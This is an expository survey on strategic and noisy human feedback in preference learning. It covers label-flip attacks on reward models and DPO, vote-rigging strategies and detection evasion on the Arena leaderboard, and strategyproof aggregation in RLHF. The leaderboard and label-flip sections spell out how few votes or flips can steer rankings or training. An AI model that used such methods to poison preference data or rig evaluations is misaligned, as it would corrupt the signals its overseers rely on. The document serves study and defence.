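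Noise that isn't strategic does less harm when there is enough data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random choice under the Bradley–Terry model made 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from their noiseless versions. Rewards still improved with scale in the same pattern as without the noise, although the researchers suspect that averaging it out takes extra comparisons.

Which labels are flipped matters more than how many. Wu compared two models with flips on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the large-gap pairs left it largely intact. In the smaller model, 40% of predictions reversed with the small-gap flips and 23% with the large-gap flips.

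Wu's result doesn't necessarily contradict the two-answer calculation, where flips in lopsided votes moved the gap most. That calculation changed one vote among 100 on the same pair, whereas Wu reversed every label in a group of pairs, and a reward model applies what it learns from one pair to others. Wu suggests that the model learns a disproportionate amount from close pairs.

If that is right, it helps strategic raters, because lies are also hardest to notice on close pairs. In a separate experiment by Wu, 50 people agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time. Statistical tests could detect even 10% of flipped labels, but they required several trained models or a reference model known to be clean, which developers don't normally have.

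### Flips that follow a pattern

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, made flips depend on features of the answers, such as length. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They also tested their method, FA-DPO, which estimates the chance that each label is flipped and corrects for it. These results are for a one-billion-parameter model on HH_Golden, a dataset with an especially clear difference between chosen and rejected answers. The win rate is how often another AI system chose the model's answers after preference training over its answers before, with ties counted as half.

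| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, accuracy | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| DPO, win rate | 87.0% | 34.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 26.9% |
| FA-DPO, accuracy | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| FA-DPO, win rate | 88.7% | 88.9% | 82.9% | 87.7% | 78.6% |

Under ordinary DPO, flipping 10% of the labels turned a model that usually did better than its starting point into one that usually did worse, while accuracy stayed above 93%. The damage varied a lot between datasets. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate fell from 67% to 56% with 20% of the labels flipped, then rose back to 64% with 40% flipped, even though accuracy had dropped almost to chance.

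FA-DPO did this well even though the researchers deliberately let it use only answer length to estimate the flips. They had simulated the flips with a formula based on length, how predictable the text was to the language model, and the reward gap. Strategic raters, however, needn't follow a fixed formula. When FA-DPO estimates that a label is more likely flipped than not, it can train the model towards the opposite answer, which could reverse the votes of a minority with sincere but recognisable tastes.

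Methods that protect against random flips may not protect against patterned ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that favoured shorter answers. Once the patterned flips reached 20%, a method that explicitly models noise did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method gives some pairs less weight, and its performance declined more gradually.

All these experiments treat the original labels as correct, which is doubtful. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a model disagreed with (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries), and training on the flipped labels gave better results than training on the originals. Some of the flips in these experiments may therefore correct wrong labels, and the supposedly clean data may already include dishonest ones.

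None of the flips described so far were meant to bring about a particular result, so research on deliberate attacks is closer to strategic rating. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) summarises findings that an attacker who can only add false comparisons may need many of them, whereas one who can choose which existing labels to flip can steer training towards a chosen behaviour by flipping a small subset. An ordinary rater has less power than either attacker, because she can flip only the comparisons she receives.

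### Ratings and comparisons under the same noise

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated raters who judged 10,000 short clips of robots and cars in virtual environments, either scoring each clip from 1 to 10 or choosing the better of two. To make the errors comparable, they added random noise to the scores and to the true rewards from which they derived the comparisons, so the flipped comparisons were mostly between clips with similar true rewards.

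As noise increased, the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely under both formats. Both lost more accuracy than a third kind of feedback, which assigned values to typical situations instead of whole clips. Metz and colleagues use their results to challenge the assumption that comparisons are superior.

Their simulated raters made mistakes but had no stake in the outcome. A strategic rater distorts the data systematically, for example by giving a 10 to every clip she likes and a 1 to every other, or by flipping only the comparisons that hurt her favourite. No published experiment seems to have trained reward models on both exaggerated ratings and flipped comparisons of the same answers.

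## Strategic votes on public leaderboards of language models

The Bradley–Terry model also ranks finished AI systems on public leaderboards, where anyone who visits the website can be a rater. The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. It works as follows:

1. A visitor enters a prompt.
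2. The site picks two models at random and shows their answers without naming the models.
3. The visitor votes for the better answer, calls a tie or moves on without voting.
4. The site reveals the names and records the vote.
5. A Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes gives each model a score, and the scores determine the public ranking.

Arena shows the scores on a scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 50 points gives the higher-scoring model only a 57% chance of winning a vote.

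A higher rank can bring a developer publicity, customers and funding. Arena sells evaluations to developers, and in October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Gamblers also have a stake in the rankings, as Mousterou pointed out in January 2025 that the betting site Polymarket was using the leaderboard for bets on which AI model would be top at the end of the month.

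A visitor can't exaggerate how much she prefers an answer, because a vote records only which answer she says is better. But she can vote repeatedly, so her influence on the ranking depends on how many votes it takes to change it and how many the site lets her cast.

### Votes between two other models

Suppose a strategic voter wants model T to overtake model B, which ranks just above it. A third model, C, is much weaker. Visitors have compared each pair 100 times.

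| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| B and T | 52–48 |
| B and C | 70–30 |
| T and C | 71–29 |

B leads T by 122 wins to 119. Four more votes for T over B would put T first. Five more votes for C over B would also put T first, even though T isn't in any of those comparisons. M used the same tactic when she buried B.

Votes that involve neither T nor B can also change which of the two ranks higher, because pairings on real leaderboards are uneven. If T has mostly faced C while B has mostly faced a fourth model, D, a vote for C over D makes T's past wins count for more and B's for less. If T and B had each faced every other model equally often, a vote between C and D could not change the order of T and B.

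Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested how far strategic votes can raise a model's ranking. In one simulation, their two strategies raised the target model by an average of five or six places, even though none of the new votes included that model.

### Two voting strategies on 55 models

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested strategic voting using a public Arena dataset of over 100,000 votes on 55 models. They targeted each model in turn and added up to 10,000 strategic votes on randomly drawn pairs.

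Researchers compared two strategies for promoting a target model. In the greedy strategy, the rater recalculates the scores for each possible vote and casts the vote that helps the target most. The simpler strategy is to vote for the target if it is in the pair and otherwise for the weaker model.

| | Greedy strategy | Simple strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 20 places | 15 places |
| Models that gained more than ten places | 23 | 21 |
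| Models that moved into the top five | 8 | 15 |

The simple strategy works partly because surprising results change a Bradley–Terry fit the most, as they do when developers train a reward model. The greedy strategy accounts only for the immediate effect of each vote, which may explain why it did worse near the top of the ranking.

A fairly large share of the models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, under 2% of the total. Under the greedy strategy, every model below second place could rise by at least one place. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they already had more votes.

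The best predictor of a large gain in rank was the number of rivals within 50 points above the target. A model with many rivals just above it can pass several of them with a small rise in its score. Command R, for instance, climbed from 41st to 21st.

Fleisig and colleagues also varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, and the number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion. Arena's main text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, so 2% of it would be 100,000. Its leaderboards for code and search are closer in size to the test data. But the larger test datasets contained resampled copies of the same votes, so the test doesn't measure how a ranking changes as new visitors arrive.

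### How few votes are enough

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with Arena's developers on a simulation using about 1.67 million past votes on 129 models. The simulated attacker voted only when the target model appeared. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model there took 3,127. Raising the last-placed model by four places took 381.

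These figures exclude prompts for which the target didn't appear. With 129 models and two in each comparison, a given model comes up about once in 65 prompts. The three attacks therefore took about 45,000, 206,000 and 24,000 prompts.

Min and colleagues used a similar set of 1.7 million votes but let the attacker vote on every pair. For six models with an average rank of 92nd, 5,000 votes raised the target model by about five places and 20,000 votes raised it by about ten. When the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target, the target rose one place after 5,000 comparisons and five places after 20,000.

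The paper's abstract mentions improving a model's rank with only "hundreds" of votes. That may be true for a gain of one place, but the paper's table of results by number of votes starts at 5,000. The paper also reports tests on 22 other models, ranked between 3rd and 64th, which gained only about two places on average. Those ranked 3rd to 5th each gained at most one place.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (May 2026), Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi changed the top model with far fewer votes. They estimated the influence of each vote in an Arena dataset of 57,477 votes on 64 models, then changed the most influential ones. Flipping three votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough. In a related test on the whole ranking, flipping, deleting or adding 30 votes at random had almost no effect.

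| Study | Existing votes | What the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Her votes on random pairs | Two or three places for under 2,000 votes |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | Her votes on random pairs | About five places for 5,000 votes |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.67 million | Her votes on random pairs that include the target | Second to first for 696 votes and 45,000 prompts |
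| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 57,477 | Which pairs to add, or which past votes to change | A new leader after nine added votes or three flips |

The studies agree that a small share of the votes can change a ranking. Their estimates differ mainly because they assume attackers with different powers. An ordinary visitor to Arena can't flip or delete other people's votes or choose which pairs she sees. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues revealed pairs one at a time, their method needed about 74 votes on average to move a model across a chosen boundary in the ranking, compared with about 92 for the method of Min and colleagues. These averages cover seven datasets, two of them from sport.

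Three flips can change the leader only if the top two models are almost level, in which case a careful reader would not make much of their order anyway. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test, in which the margin of error around the new leader's score must lie entirely above the old leader's. They applied it at one boundary in each dataset, where it required 13 times as many changes on average. For 22nd place in the Arena data, the number of flips needed rose from one to 12.

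All three voting studies also assume that the attacker can usually tell which models wrote the answers. Huang and colleagues assumed the attacker would be right 95% of the time. In simulations by Min and colleagues, hiding the models' names in half of the comparisons cut the target's gain from about ten places to between four and six. Honest votes from other visitors offered less protection, with 100,000 of them lowering the target by only about one place.

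### Manipulation without false votes

A visitor can also help a model while voting honestly, by choosing prompts that suit it. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding up to 10,000 real comparisons in the language where the model did best. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian. Some models moved up after as few as 500 added prompts.

Choosing which pairs of models to add votes for can also change the top model. This happened in one version of the test by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, even though all nine added votes went to the model with the higher score, as one would expect of honest votes.

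A developer can also enter more models. Because the fit behaves like a Borda count, adding copies of a model that loses to the target but beats the target's rivals can raise the target's rank, much as paraphrases of C helped A in the five-rater example. Adding ten copies of another model raised one target by 15 places, though most gains were between one and seven places. Combining copies with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places.

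Pairwise voting limits what a visitor can report about two answers, but visitors still choose their prompts and developers choose which models to enter. These choices can affect the leaderboard as much as false votes do.

### Defences and their costs

Huang and colleagues consider a login requirement the most effective way to make extra accounts expensive. Arena could then limit the number of votes per account. Users in their data had cast 3.5 votes on average, so a limit of 100 would affect at most 3.5% of them, while an attacker who wanted 5,000 votes would need 50 accounts. But people may use the site differently once they can't be anonymous, which would change whose preferences the ranking reflects.

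Arena could also look for suspicious voting. Huang and colleagues designed a test that compares a user's votes with those of typical users. It is set to wrongly flag about one honest user in a hundred. The test catches an attacker who votes at random when the target model is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking in those comparisons. To catch the second kind of attacker, they suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them stands out. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the published ranking less accurate.

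An attacker can also hide by casting some ordinary votes. Min and colleagues found that making about a fifth of the votes ordinary could cut one strategy's detection rate to 20% while reducing its gain by less than 15%.

They also tried discarding votes that contradict the existing scores. The strictest filter dropped every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, and it reduced the gain from ten places to six or seven. Such a filter would also discard honest minority votes. If 75% of visitors prefer X to Y, it keeps their votes and drops the other 25%, so X seems to win every time.

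Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping visitors from viewing many comparisons without voting. This would hinder an attacker who waits for her target model to appear, but an honest visitor who can't decide might have to guess. They also suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, which would limit the effect of submitting many prompts in one language. A vote in a rarely used language would then count for more than a vote in English.

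Their other proposal changes the aggregation rule to give less weight to wins by low-ranked models. This should also weaken false votes for C over B, but they tested it only against added copies. With their preferred setting, the largest gain from copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The new weights also changed the ranking without any manipulation, reversing the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models.

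Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that operators could delay an update, or report it more cautiously, when a few votes would reverse it. Honest voters would lose little beyond waiting longer for their votes to show.

### What has happened outside simulations

All four studies used copies of past votes, and none of the researchers tried to move a live ranking. Two of the teams warned Arena in August and September 2024, before publishing. Arena's developers co-wrote the paper by Huang and colleagues, which includes a note that they were not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. According to the paper, the site already had bot protection, limits on voting rates and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and further tests for bots.

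The note is from January 2025, and operators would not know about an attack that their checks did not detect. At least one person has claimed online to have rigged votes to win bets on the ranking. Arena's operators disputed that the method would work, and nobody has confirmed the claim.

Arena's operators have also rejected the criticism that its procedures favour large providers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Decoder reported this criticism, which came from a study of more than 2 million comparison records. It concerns how Arena treats developers, not whether visitors vote honestly.

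Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found similar tactics in the elections of two Pacific island countries, Kiribati and Nauru. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and Nauru uses a version that gives much less weight to lower places. The research found strategic voting and the nomination of extra candidates in both countries, but with far less effect in Nauru. Nauru's system inspired the new weights that Fleisig and colleagues propose.

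## Strategic raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback

A visitor to a leaderboard can only move a model up or down, but a rater in RLHF can change how a model answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues work out how much a rater could gain from this by lying. In their model, k raters each compare n pairs of answers that the developers chose in advance. Each answer has d features, which are numbers such as its length or its count of jokes. A rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of these:

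reward = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + … + wd × feature d

Each rater's weights are private, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Developers use these choices to try to choose the policy, or way of responding to prompts, with the highest average reward across raters. A strategic rater answers every comparison as if she had different weights.

A method counts as strategyproof if a rater's honest weights give her at least as high an expected reward as any false ones, whatever the others report. A rater might still gain under a strategyproof method by flipping hand-picked labels in a way that matches no set of weights.

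### Lying under existing methods

Neither of the two earlier methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues examine is strategyproof. Both methods fit each rater's reward separately. One maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' total reward, and the other maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

Their example for the first method has two raters and two features. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Answer *a* scores 0.5 on both features, while answer *b* scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both raters are honest, *a* wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If rater 1 claims a weight of −1 on the second feature, she cancels out rater 2's preference and *b* wins by 0.75 to 0.5, which raises her reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

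A single rater who lies can also do much more harm than she gains, by claiming to care about something that no rater cares about. Suppose five raters judge answers on detail and emoji. Raters 1 to 4 give detail a weight of 1, rater 5 gives it −0.1, and all five give emoji a weight of 0.

| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1 | 0 |
| Emoji | 0 | 10 |
| Total reward, rater 5 honest | 3.9 | 0 |
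| Total reward, rater 5 claims a weight of 0.4 on emoji | 3.9 | 4 |

The lie makes Y win. Rater 5 gains 0.1 and each of the others loses 1. She would have to exaggerate her real dislike of detail more than fortyfold to get the same result. Lying about emoji works better because the two answers differ so much in how many they have.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one such lie can take the average reward from close to its maximum to almost zero. In their construction, the k − 1 honest raters have mild preferences, each with weights only 1/(k − 1) as large as the model allows, and the liar claims the full amount. She can outweigh all of them because the amount she can exaggerate grows with the number of raters.

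Rater 5 has this much influence because developers fit each rater separately. To claim the false weight, she would choose Y over X 98% of the time, instead of her honest 52%. If developers pooled all five raters' answers on this pair, her false answers would lower X's share only from 68% to 59%, and X would still win.

### The cost of a strategyproof method

One might hope to find a method that removes the incentive to lie and still chooses a good policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy. They do this by turning RLHF into an election:

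1. Take one prompt with at least four possible answers, and give each answer a feature of its own. A rater's weights are then simply her rewards for the answers, and they can express any order of preference.
2. Convert each ranking into rewards, with 1 for the first choice, slightly less than 1 for the second, and close to 0 for the rest.
3. Feed these rewards to the RLHF method and declare its answer the winner. If nobody can gain by lying to the method, nobody can gain by lying in the election.
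4. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either one rater's favourite always wins or only two answers can ever win.

The winner can be a bad answer whether one rater is a dictator or only two answers can ever win. Suppose rater 1 of five is the dictator. She gives one answer a reward of 1 and another 0.99, while the other four raters give the first 0 and the second 1. Her favourite wins with an average reward of 0.2, although the other answer averages 0.998. If instead only two answers can ever win, all the raters might agree that the only good answers are two others, and the winner's average reward would then be close to 0.

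These steps apply to a deterministic method that receives the exact reported rewards. But learning from noisy comparisons introduces randomness, as does sampling answers from a language model. For these cases, the proof uses a later theorem by Gibbard, which shows that any strategyproof voting rule involving chance is a lottery over dictatorships and rules limited to two options.

The proof has a gap here. A ranking of A, B, C doesn't reveal whether a rater would prefer B for certain or a coin flip between A and C. Gibbard's theorem for voting rules requires honesty to be best for raters with either preference, but step 3 guarantees this only for a rater whose rewards match those assigned in step 2. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) notes that describing all the strategyproof rules for people who compare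 lotteries by expected reward is a long-standing open problem. The proof therefore establishes the factor of k for methods that don't use chance, but extending it to methods that do requires a further argument.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, replaces the average with a median. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's answers most probable.) It works as follows:

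1. Fit each rater's weights separately from her own comparisons.
2. Around each fit, draw a confidence set, which contains all the weights that are reasonably consistent with her answers.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and take the median for each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks, to get all the medians that could be correct.
4. Score each policy by its reward under whichever of these medians is worst for it.
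5. Choose the policy with the best worst-case score.

In the emoji example, when the weights are known exactly, the median weight is 1 on detail and 0 on emoji whether or not rater 5 lies, so X wins.

The guarantee against lying requires that the feature averages a policy can reach fill a box, meaning that the system can set each feature anywhere in its range regardless of the others. Suppose every feature runs from −1 to 1. The best policy then sets a feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. With an odd number of raters, the median is positive exactly when most raters' weights are. The method thus amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, and a majority vote between two options is strategyproof. A rater gains nothing by exaggerating a weight, because only its sign counts.

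With limited data, some incentive to lie remains. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gain from lying ≤ C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

Here C is a constant, and κ is large if the rater's comparisons leave some possible policies poorly tested. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the bound.

In an example with one feature and three raters, the confidence sets put rater 1's weight between −2 and −1, rater 2's between −0.2 and 0.5, and rater 3's between 0.3 and 1. The median could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.5, so the system cautiously sets the feature to 0. If rater 2's true weight is 0.15 but she answers as if it were 1, her range might become 0.65 to 1.35. The median would then lie between 0.3 and 1, and the system would set the feature to 1. She gains only 0.15, because when the sign of a rater's weight is in doubt, she usually doesn't care much about the feature. With more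 comparisons, her honest range would no longer include zero and she wouldn't need to lie.

For the policy's shortfall from the best possible average reward, Kleine Buening and colleagues give this bound:

shortfall ≤ C × √(d × log(k/δ)/k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

The term κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The paper proves the same bound for raters who exaggerate to protect their signs, as rater 2 did, and extends both bounds to tasks with several steps.

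The data requirements are large. Doubling the number of raters doubles the part of the bound that contains n, so each rater would need to make four times as many comparisons to compensate. The constant also includes a factor that grows roughly as e^R, where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 5 when R is 1 and about 150 when R is 5. It grows because raters who almost always make the same choice reveal little about how strong their preferences are.

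The other part of the bound is supposed to vanish as more raters join, because the median is said to approach the mean. It does if the raters' weights are spread symmetrically, but not if they are lopsided. In the college-advice chatbot example, the mean weight on mentioning Pell Grants is 0.4 and the median is −1, no matter how many people are asked. The method would leave the grants out, leaving people 0.4 points worse off on average. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, even when those feelings are sincere.

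### When the features don't fill a box

Language models often can't vary their features independently. Suppose an answer can be detailed or brief but not both, and the developers know everyone's reported weights exactly.

| Rater | Weight on detail | Weight on brevity | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Detailed |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | Brief |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | Brief |
| Median | 4 | 5 | Brief |

If rater 1 claims a weight of 7 on detail, the median weight on detail rises to 6 and the detailed answer wins, against the wishes of the other two raters. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, since this example has no estimation error. If the features filled a box, the system would give everyone an answer both fully detailed and fully brief.

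The assumption also explains why the impossibility result doesn't apply to the method. In the proof of that result, each answer has its own feature, so making one answer more likely makes the others less likely. The reachable averages therefore form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, not a box.

### Would ratings or rankings change these results?

Kleine Buening and colleagues study only comparisons, so any conclusion about other formats is an inference from their proofs.

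The examples of lying assume that developers have learned each rater's reported weights exactly, which they could also do from numeric ratings. A rater would then claim a large weight by giving extreme scores instead of by answering more consistently. Rankings without noise would reveal the proportions between her weights but not their overall size. Even if developers then scaled every rater's weights to the same length, the emoji lie would still work. X would win by 3 to 0 if Rater 5 were honest, but Y would win by 10 to 4 if she claimed to care only about emoji.

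The impossibility result should apply to all three formats, for the same reason that numeric scores don't avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

The protection that the median provides should also carry over if the box assumption holds. Only the signs of the weights matter, so a wider rating scale gives a liar no more influence. The exact bounds wouldn't carry over, because they depend on the errors of a Bradley–Terry fit. The format that lets developers estimate the weights most precisely would leave the smallest incentive to lie.

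### Voting on each choice

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box assumption by having raters vote on choices instead of features. In their model, the system repeatedly chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, and rewards are again weighted sums of features. They prove that settling each choice by a separate vote is strategyproof if an extra vote for an option never makes the system less likely to choose it. One such rule picks a rater at random for each choice and follows that rater's vote.

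They also prove that ordinary pooled RLHF matches this random-rater rule on average if raters always choose the option they prefer, each rater has the same weight on every choice, and the system faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. If raters sometimes choose the option they like less, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, each can gain by doing so less often. No report is best, because a more consistent one always does slightly better.

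This seems to conflict with the five-rater example, where M made A win by falsely saying that C and D beat B. The results differ because of how developers use the fitted rewards. Suppose the system receives a random pair of the four answers and chooses between them with the fitted probabilities. M's honest scores for the chosen answers then average 4.60 if she is honest and 4.37 if she lies, because her lie makes the system pick C or D over B more often. Lying helps her only if the system always gives the top-scoring answer. A language model trained hard to favour high rewards is closer to that case.

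Letting random raters decide can also reduce welfare, because a large majority that mildly opposes something usually gets its way over a small group that strongly wants it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no limit in the worst case. On four datasets of real human choices, including 2,387 people's preferences between language model responses, they found that the rule lost only a limited share of welfare.

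### Weighting raters by accuracy

Some questions have a correct answer that developers can check later. For these, Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose giving more weight to raters who turn out to be right. Each rater reports a probability, from 0 to 1, that one response is better than another. Developers average the reports using the raters' current weights, train on the result, find out which response was in fact better, and update:

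new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

A rater who wants as much weight as possible should report her true belief. If she thinks the first response has a 60% chance of being better, her expected squared error is 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.40 if she reports 1.

Only some rules that use numeric ratings encourage lying, depending on the formula that sets a rater's weight. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give an example of a rule that awards a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of up to 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater whose true estimate is 0.6 would expect a weight of 0.3 if she reported it, but 0.6 if she reported 0.8 or more. They also prove that a common update, which multiplies the weight by e^(−η × error), where η is a positive constant, encourages exaggeration.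 Estimating the correct answers from the raters' own reports also fails, because raters can then gain weight by agreeing with the majority.

Under their own rule, the average extra error compared with relying on the best rater throughout shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The 2026 paper adds a version that needs only one rater per round.

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters care about the final policy, not about their weight. The formula offers some protection against such raters, but little against an occasional lie. With five equally weighted raters, 100 rounds of one comparison each, and the recommended α of about 0.12, a rater who believes 0.6 and reports 1 raises the group's average for that comparison by 0.08. On average, she loses only 2% of her weight. If she did this every round, she would end with about 14% of the weight she would have had if she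 had reported honestly.

The need for a correct answer is a more serious limit. The 2026 paper's main example is traffic, where road sensors can later show whether a route was congested, but no similar measurement can show which of two bedtime stories is better.

### Paying for honesty

Payments can discourage lying even when there is no correct answer to check. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers groups that each supply a reward model and might misreport it. The usual approach charges each participant for the loss that their report causes everyone else. In the emoji example, rater 5's lie causes the other four a total loss of 4, so she would pay 4 to gain 0.1, but would pay nothing if she were honest.

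The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on separate rewards for harmlessness and humour, and simulated groups that misreported them. A group could benefit from misreporting unless the scheme included payments, which made honesty the best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and the scheme also requires developers to convert rewards into money.

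*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods of paying people for honest opinions, such as Bayesian truth serum, that work when nobody can immediately observe a correct answer. If a rater also cares about the policy, the payment would have to outweigh what she could gain by changing the policy.

### Evidence from human raters

None of these mechanisms seems to have been tested on people who had something to gain by lying about a language model's answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments. Hao and Duan's 2024 simulation used real Reddit posts but randomly generated the raters' preferences and the correct answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed choices made by people who were not taking part in a test of strategic behaviour.

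*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) uses recorded human judgements to test a different kind of manipulation, by whoever assigns items to raters. If Alice tends to call health answers unsafe and Bob tends to call political answers unsafe, an organiser can raise the number of "unsafe" labels by assigning health answers to Alice and political answers to Bob. Both raters stay honest and do the same amount of work.

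In one test, 104 people each supplied three judgements of chatbot safety. The organiser used their past judgements to choose the assignments, and a two-billion-parameter language model then learned from the results. The share of new responses that the model flagged as unsafe was 63 percentage points higher than when assignments ignored past judgements, but only 5 points higher with a different split of the same data. In another test, using numeric ratings of hazards in road videos, the researchers could move the trained model's scores by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction.

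An organiser who assigns the comparisons could influence whose preferences the developers learn well. Making lies unprofitable doesn't prevent this, since nobody lies, and neither does the pessimistic median, which takes the assignment as given. In the road test, Liu and colleagues narrowed the gap between models steered up and models steered down by fixing some assignments in advance, under a public rule that didn't use anyone's judgements.

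## Experiments that rate and compare the same answers

A developer who suspects a rater of lying first needs to know how often honest raters contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 1971 showing that people sometimes choose one option over another but give a higher number to the one they rejected.

### How often the formats disagree

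Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of feedback on the same answers. Thirteen paid workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose the better of two or marked them equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgements of each item and turned the ratings into comparisons, so scores of 5 and 4 counted as a preference for the first answer. They also gave both tasks to the model GPT-3.5 Turbo. The formats disagreed on 59.4% of 500 pairs for the workers and 58% of 42,000 pairs for the model. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.)

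| | Workers | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings tie, comparison has a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Comparison ties, ratings have a winner | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons involved a tie. Ratings often tied because about 80% of the scores were above 4, which left only three common values. But when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

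These reversals were more common between answers of similar quality. The workers' ratings of the two answers differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats produced the same winner and 1.28 points when they produced opposite winners.

The format may not have caused all of this, since different people did the two tasks. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one worker's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side marked a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings matched the comparisons 63.1% of the time. Ratings and comparisons therefore disagreed about as often as workers making the same comparisons disagreed with each other. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because three people's combined judgement should be steadier than one person's.

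In another test, workers saw two answers side by side but still scored each from 1 to 7. For 58% of pairs, these scores disagreed with the scores for answers shown alone, even though both sets were numeric. The researchers think people notice different qualities when they see two answers together.

Among the workers who explained their choices, those who scored a bad answer usually named one fault, while those who compared answers wrote more about the differences. According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser answers higher but favour accuracy when they compare. However, in one of the paper's examples, workers chose the denser answer in a comparison and marked it down in a rating. The explanations show that people's attention shifted, but not that it always shifted in the same direction.

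Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that a newer model, Llama-3.1-70B, also gave scores that conflicted with its comparisons, on 23.3% of pairs. The conflicts fell to 14.9% when they used a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

### What the format does to trained models

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from a small language model. The researchers measured how often these picks beat answers from an older OpenAI model, and how much more often they did so than randomly picked answers.

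| How people judged the picks | Gain with ratings as training data | Gain with comparisons as training data |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The reward model trained on comparisons did better when people compared the answers the models picked, and the one trained on ratings did slightly better when people rated them. In a further test with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, each format still favoured the model trained on it when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so the fitting method doesn't explain the pattern. A developer could make a system look better by choosing the evaluation format, even if every rater were honest.

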